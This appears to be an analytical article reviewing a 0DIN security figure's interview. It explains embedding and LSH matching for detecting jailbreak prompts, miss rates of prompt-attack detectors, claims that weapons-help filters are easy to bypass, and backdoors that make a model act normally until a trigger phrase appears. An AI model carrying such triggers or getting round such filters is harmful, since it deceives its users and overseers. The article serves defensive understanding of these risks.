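An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example:

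| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| How do I reset my router? | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Restore my wifi box to factory settings | (0.8, 0.3) |
| How long should I roast a chicken? | (−0.2, 0.9) |

If each request is drawn as an arrow from the center of a graph, the two router requests point in nearly the same direction, about 14 degrees apart. The chicken question is about 96 degrees from the first router request. A filter that counted shared words would wrongly rate those two as more similar, because they share "how" and "I", while the two router requests share only "my".

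Comparing each new prompt with every stored attack would be slow for a large collection. LSH gives each embedding a short code that similar embeddings often share. A common method draws random lines through the center of the graph and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on which side of the line the arrow falls. The chance that a line separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, which is about 8% for the two router requests and 53% for the first router request and the chicken.

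With three lines, the two router requests get the same code about 78% of the time, while the chicken question gets the same code as the first router request only 10% of the time. The system compares a new prompt only with stored attacks that have the same code. Real systems use more lines and several sets of codes, so that one set can find a match that another missed.

Figueroa is right that exact text matching fails on reworded prompts. He gave no error rates for his replacement, so it is harder to judge how well it works. The closest evidence comes from trained classifiers, which work differently. Silverstein and colleagues found that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of attacks written in fluent English, though it missed only 24% of all the attacks in the test. So a detector that does much more than match fixed phrases can still miss most reworded attacks.

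Keeping a detector up to date may matter as much as how it works. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared several detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. The baseline detector missed 2.0% of attacks, while one that kept learning from new prompts missed 0.2%.

Verry's main objection was that signatures have never protected anyone against an attack nobody has seen before. Figueroa replied that his signatures still match when someone rewords the prompt. That is an improvement, but a new attack may not resemble anything in the database. Blue41's *prompt injection 101* describes comparison with known attacks as effective but dependent on expert threat hunters to maintain it. 0DIN sells that upkeep, so of Figueroa's claims, his claim about signatures helps its business most directly.

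Figueroa hoped to turn the signatures into a shared standard in about two months and to publish a white paper on them. 0DIN's index of public work in August 2026 includes neither. It does include scoring systems, such as the one in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which rates how serious a jailbreak is but does not detect it. The signatures remain part of 0DIN's subscription feed.

He also promised a "prompt firewall" for the first quarter of 2026. That was probably SusFactor, which McBride announced as a beta in late July. Its developers built it on 0DIN's model for catching duplicate reports, so the matching work has led to a product but not yet to a standard.

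### A plateau, then agents

Figueroa told Verry that AI models were starting to plateau "because there's no more data". He expected developers to buy private data next, for example by offering a hospital a large discount in exchange for its records. He also expected them to put their effort into agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. He said he had called 2025 the year of agents that January.

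The plateau did not happen, least of all in security. Krikorian's warning about flaw-finding dates from April 2026, and AI Council ties it to the arrival of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Figueroa may have been right that public training data was running short, but models kept improving anyway. Later in the same interview, he said that today's AI is the worst it will ever be. That claim is hard to reconcile with a plateau, and it has held up much better.

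Figueroa's prediction about agents was right. HackMiami's 2026 program covered both red-team work with agents and the risks of automating with them, and 0DIN now markets its testing for agents too. But the prediction was fairly safe by October 2025, since Aardvark, released the day before he spoke, was already an agent.

### Wider risks and regulation

Most of Figueroa's wider concerns are about misuse. He said companies with AI models were already working out how to block misinformation before the 2026 American midterm elections, and he worried about AI-generated video. He also said the filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons were "very easy to bypass". He based this on what researchers send to 0DIN and gave no success rates.

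He also worried about hidden triggers in Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, then do something harmful. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this kind of backdoor in 2024, but Figueroa offered no evidence that DeepSeek's models contain one.

Near the end of the interview, Verry mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI is going "in a bad place". Figueroa said "Yeah", then talked about how quickly companies were releasing new features. He took no position there on human extinction or government regulation. He wanted security companies to share standards and worry less about competing, because there was more work than they could handle.
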